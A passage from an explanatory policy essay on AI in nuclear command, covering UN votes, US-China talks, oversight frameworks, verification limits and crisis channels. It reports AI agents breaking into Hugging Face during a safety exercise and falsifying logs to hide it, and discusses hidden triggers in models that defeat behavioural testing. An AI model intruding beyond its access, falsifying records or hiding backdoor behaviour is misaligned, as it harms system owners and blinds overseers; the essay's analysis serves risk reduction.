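However, Russia's own phrase, "a decisive role", is no clearer. Russia's list of unwelcome terms also includes predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. Lawyers may lack agreed definitions of these, but engineers can define the first three for a particular system. For example, they can measure how often a warning program raises a false alarm, or check whether it records the data behind each alert. An agreement without such terms would contain little that could be tested.

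States could negotiate a definition of "meaningful", as the Chinese scholar Tianjiao Jiang has proposed, or they could write rules that don't need one. For example, an engineer could tell whether a design complied with the rule "No computer may send a launch order unless two officers have each turned a key" without deciding what counts as meaningful.

### The vote at the United Nations

States without nuclear weapons have asked for more. Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico introduced the draft of *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI in nuclear command. In the final text, resolution 80/23, the Assembly demanded human control and oversight of the whole nuclear command system, whether or not it uses AI. It urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies that put this into practice and that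 rule out systems that start a decision on nuclear use by themselves. It also invited them to report on how they do so, where national security allows. The resolution does not ban AI from nuclear command, and Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states.

The Assembly's disarmament committee approved the draft on 6 November 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The opponents were the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic (United Nations, 2025, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*). No nuclear weapons state voted in favour (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026, *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*), so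 China, India and Pakistan, which did not vote against it, presumably abstained.

The British and French votes are puzzling, because the resolution cites their policy of human control with approval. The two countries may have objected to its framing, since each of its three main demands applies "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons", a goal that nuclear-armed states rarely welcome as a premise. They may also have objected to the request to publish how the controls work.

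The United States also opposed a separate resolution on military AI in general, though it had supported an earlier version in 2024. Its delegation said the text risked leading to global governance with centralised control over a critical technology. Klare thinks the nuclear vote fits the same outlook. But the United States repeated its promise to keep a human in the loop five months later, so it seems to object more to international oversight of the principle than to the principle itself.

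That broader resolution led to the first meeting on military AI under UN auspices, held in Geneva on 15–17 June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes it as an informal exchange between governments and non-governmental organisations. The nuclear resolution put its subject on the agenda of the Assembly's next session, where India made its October statement, but there is little public sign of a second vote in 2026.

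Other forums have done no better at bringing nuclear-armed states into an agreement. The 2026 NPT conference ended without an agreed document. In December the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called for human control and mentioned both early warning and command. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

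### Washington and Beijing

After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in September 2026, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with an exchange due by November, and a channel for reporting incidents. China said in its account of the meeting that AI "must be kept under human control". War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) quotes both accounts and notes that the plans include no enforcement or verification. The Chinese statement applies to all AI, which makes it much broader than the 2024 statement, but it is also vaguer. Neither quoted account mentions nuclear command.

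*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI. In early November, War on the Rocks still described the promised exchange as upcoming. There is no public evidence that the dialogue has covered nuclear command, though an incident channel could carry a message about it.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) introduces a new project at the University of Pennsylvania. Perry World House doubts that three major nuclear powers with unresolved disputes can rebuild the old treaty system, but thinks they might agree on the combination of AI and nuclear weapons more easily than on either alone. Their similar promises support that hope,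 but a rule against a useful planning tool would be harder to agree on.

### Limits for each function

A single rule for all of NC3 would apply equally to spell-checking software and an attack-warning program, so several proposals set different limits for different functions.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* proposes a common method for the Pentagon and the agency that maintains American warheads. It would apply the strictest oversight where a failure could directly cause escalation or weaken deterrence. A model that predicts how a warhead ages would face lighter rules than one that advises on a response to an attack, although it could still leak weapon designs if it were poorly secured. The framework would include three kinds of test:

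- How often does the model produce confident falsehoods? Testers would use data like those it would meet in service, some of them highly classified.
- How well do people supervise it? Operators would work with it while tired, distracted or under pressure.
- Can an enemy manipulate it? Specialists would attack both the software and the people using it.

The second test is far quicker than confirming a very low false alarm rate. If operators caught 29 planted errors in a row, testers could be 95% confident that the operators would miss fewer than 10% of similar errors. To confirm a miss rate below 1% with the same confidence, testers would need 299 catches in a row. Staff could run that many trials in a few weeks. However, operators who know they are being tested are likely to be more alert than usual.

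The Federation would put the Pentagon's AI office and STRATCOM in charge of applying the method. STRATCOM knows best how its officers work, but it also wants the tools, so it should not decide alone whether the tools pass. The Federation would also add AI specialists to the Nuclear Weapons Council, the senior officials who approve military requirements for nuclear weapons.

Fail-safe reviews would bring in people from outside the command. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* describes them as comprehensive, independent and periodic checks on how well a state guards against accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised nuclear use. In the September 2026 article, Isabelle Williams argues that AI undermines three assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems mostly behave as designed, that human judgement stays central, and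 that engineers can adequately test the technology. She adds that developers of advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI.

Reviewers would therefore need both kinds of expertise. They would also have to look beyond the command system, because Williams expects AI to affect nuclear decisions through intelligence, cyber operations and targeting as well. They could start with a briefing given to the president and trace each statement back to the sensor, person or program that produced it. If a supplier updated a model every month, a review every five years would examine one version in sixty. A sensible rule would require repeating the tests on each new version before it entered service.

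A simpler approach is to ban specific uses of AI. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports proposals by Jiang, of Fudan University in Shanghai, and Melanie Sisson, of the Brookings Institution in Washington. Jiang would ban AI from independently deciding whether to use nuclear weapons and from autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. Sisson would allow only humans to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command or other strategically important infrastructure. Both proposals appeared in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026), and neither the US nor the Chinese government has officially endorsed them.

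The bans on cyberattacks address a danger that most official promises leave out. A program that strayed into a rival's warning network could alarm the rival's leaders even if both countries kept humans in charge of every launch. The bans would still need careful wording. If an officer authorised a self-spreading program in January and it reached a nuclear command network in March, the officer's government could say that a human had started the attack. Requiring fresh permission before the program entered any nuclear network would close that loophole, provided the program could recognise such a network.

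### Two functions compared

A government choosing limits could ask the same four questions about every function. The next table applies them to software that routes messages through a damaged network and software that drafts options for a nuclear strike.

| Question | Message routing | Strike-option generation |
|---|---|---|
| What could an error do? | Delay or lose an order, but not create a valid one | Lead a president to choose a strike on false or incomplete grounds |
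| How long would people have to correct it? | Seconds or minutes, if they notice and send the message again | Hours in a slow crisis, about seven minutes in Blair's attack, and none after launch |
| What could check it independently? | The codes in the order, and copies sent by fixed routes | Planners with their own data and methods, if they have time |
| What happens if someone switches it off? | Fixed routes still work, if crews have maintained them | Prepared war plans remain, but new options take hours again |

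Routing looks safer on all four questions, as long as the software can only add routes. In the earlier example of an order sent by five routes, an equally reliable sixth route found by software would raise the chance of getting through from 92% to 95%. If the software failed completely, the chance would fall back to 92%. But if engineers had removed the fixed routes to save money, a software failure could stop the order. A useful limit would therefore let routing software add routes for an order but never close the fixed ones.

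Routing can still cause harm if a message is lost. The message might be an order to turn bombers back, which is probably why the American posture review refers to ending nuclear use as well as starting it. It might also be a radar reading that would have exposed a false alarm. If the message was meant for a submarine on patrol, the sender may not learn of the loss quickly, because the submarine avoids replying in case its signal reveals its position.

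The risk from strike-option software depends heavily on when people use it. In peacetime, planners could spend weeks redoing its casualty estimates and looking for options it had missed. During an attack, they would not have time. They could switch the software off at any point, but a president who had already seen its ranking could not forget it. A limit could allow the software to help prepare plans in advance, but forbid showing the president any new options it produced until a planning team had checked them without using it. In Blair's attack, that would usually mean relying on the prepared plans. In a regional crisis that lasted days, the check might take an hour or two.

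Existing promises match these risks poorly. If routing counts as critical to executing an order, the broad 2022 commitment seems to require a human for each choice of route, which would defeat the purpose of General Neuman's proposal. The narrower Biden-Xi statement places no limit on software that drafts strike options, even though that software is riskier than automated routing.

### Why rivals cannot easily check software

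Even a well-defined limit would be hard for a rival to verify. Satellites can photograph silos, and inspectors can count the warheads on a missile, but software has no visible size or shape, and a banned program could run on the same computer as a permitted one.

Cryptography solves a small part of the problem. A cryptographic hash is a short number that a computer calculates from a file, and any change to the file almost certainly changes the number. A state could give its rival the hash of an approved program without revealing the code. Years later, an inspector could recalculate the hash and confirm that the file was the same. But a matching hash would not prove that the command post was running that file, or that no other program was running elsewhere.

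Finding a second program would depend largely on luck. The American command system has an estimated 250 parts. If a state hid a forbidden program in one part of a system that size, inspectors who examined 20 parts at random would have an 8% chance of picking the right one, and they would still have to recognise the program.

Full access to the code might not be enough to verify a limit either, because inspectors generally can't interpret a trained model's parameters. They could test the model's behaviour instead, but its designers might have given it a hidden trigger. If the trigger depended on 60 yes-or-no conditions, there would be about a billion billion combinations. Testing them all at a rate of a million per second would take more than 36,000 years.

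The human role is just as hard to inspect. If the software is as flexible as the Defense Innovation Unit wants, its owner could switch it to full automation the day after an inspector found an analyst in the loop. Even if the setting never changed, the inspector could not tell whether an officer in a real crisis would examine an alert or simply approve it. Any state would also limit what the inspector could see, to protect its secrets.

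Physical barriers are easier to check than code. Inspectors could confirm that no cable connects the warning computers to the launch equipment, or that a switch can be turned only by a person. They would have to know every route to the weapon, though. Two officers in a missile field turn keys to launch its missiles, for example, but the E-6B aircraft can send launch commands to the same missiles directly, so checking the keys alone would not show that a launch requires those officers.

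People inside a state are therefore best placed to check its limits. Hart and Goldwater had access to NORAD's records in 1980 and published how many false alerts its officers had handled. An auditor today could report, without describing the code, how many AI tools contribute to nuclear warning, how often officers overruled them, and how many failed their tests. A rival would have reason to doubt such a report from a country with no independent legislature or press, but the rival would still benefit if the review prevented an accident.

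### What declarations and crisis channels can show

Without verification, states can still use confidence-building measures. War on the Rocks defines these as voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate.

A declaration shows what a government is willing to say in public, but it cannot show that the government is complying. The government's own officials can also quote it when a contractor or commander proposes something it rules out. Declarations would be more informative if they named specific functions. A rival would learn much more from "Software may classify missile tracks, but only an officer may report confidence in an attack" than from a promise of human control. A declaration could also state the rank required to change the rule, so that a field commander could not quietly relax it in wartime.

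Exchanges of practice would go further. Officers from two countries could compare how they train crews to doubt a plausible display, or work through Petrov's alarm and the 1980 chip failure together. They could also share test methods without sharing results. Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear-armed states identify which features of AI systems they find destabilising, and that these talks could take place at the existing summits on military AI or in the working groups of Creating an Environment for Nuclear Disarmament. Through such exchanges, each side could learn that the other understands the problem and uses words in the same way, but not whether it applies the methods to its most secret systems. Each side would also withhold the weaknesses that worried it most.

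A crisis channel serves a different purpose, which is to get its users an answer within minutes. Recent accidents show why the United States and China want one. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel as fierce competition tests room* (2026) reports that nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. If the target had been a nuclear command network, its owners might have mistaken the intrusion for the start of an attack.

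Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an AI incident channel would first require each government to make its major AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to report to each other and assign technical staff to the work. Sisson told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both countries' leaders. Jiang has proposed a dedicated military hotline for the same reason.

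A message through the channel might be false, or sincere but mistaken. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 of every 100 intrusions into nuclear networks are accidents and 10 are attacks. The responsible government sends a message reporting an accident after 80 of the accidents, and sends the same message to cover up six of the attacks. Of the 86 messages, 80 are true, or 93%. A recipient who knew how common accidents were would already put the chance of one at 90%, so the message raises it by only three percentage points.

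The message would be stronger evidence if an attacker had a reason not to fake it. The sender could include a command that shuts the program down, or enough technical detail for the victim to remove it. An attacker would rarely want to include either. If only one of the ten attackers did, 80 of 81 such messages, or 99%, would be true. The two sides could agree on the format and contents in advance, since no one would have time to invent them in a crisis. But the sender would have to understand its own program first, and falsified logs like those in the Hugging Face incident would slow that down.

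A communication channel also can't help if software on both sides reacts before anyone can use it. Jiang warns that automated cyber exchanges could escalate too quickly for people to intervene. States could limit defensive software on nuclear networks to isolating the affected machine, and leave any action against the other country's systems to a person. That would leave time for a call, and the other country could observe some of the restraint, since it would see whether its systems had been attacked in return.
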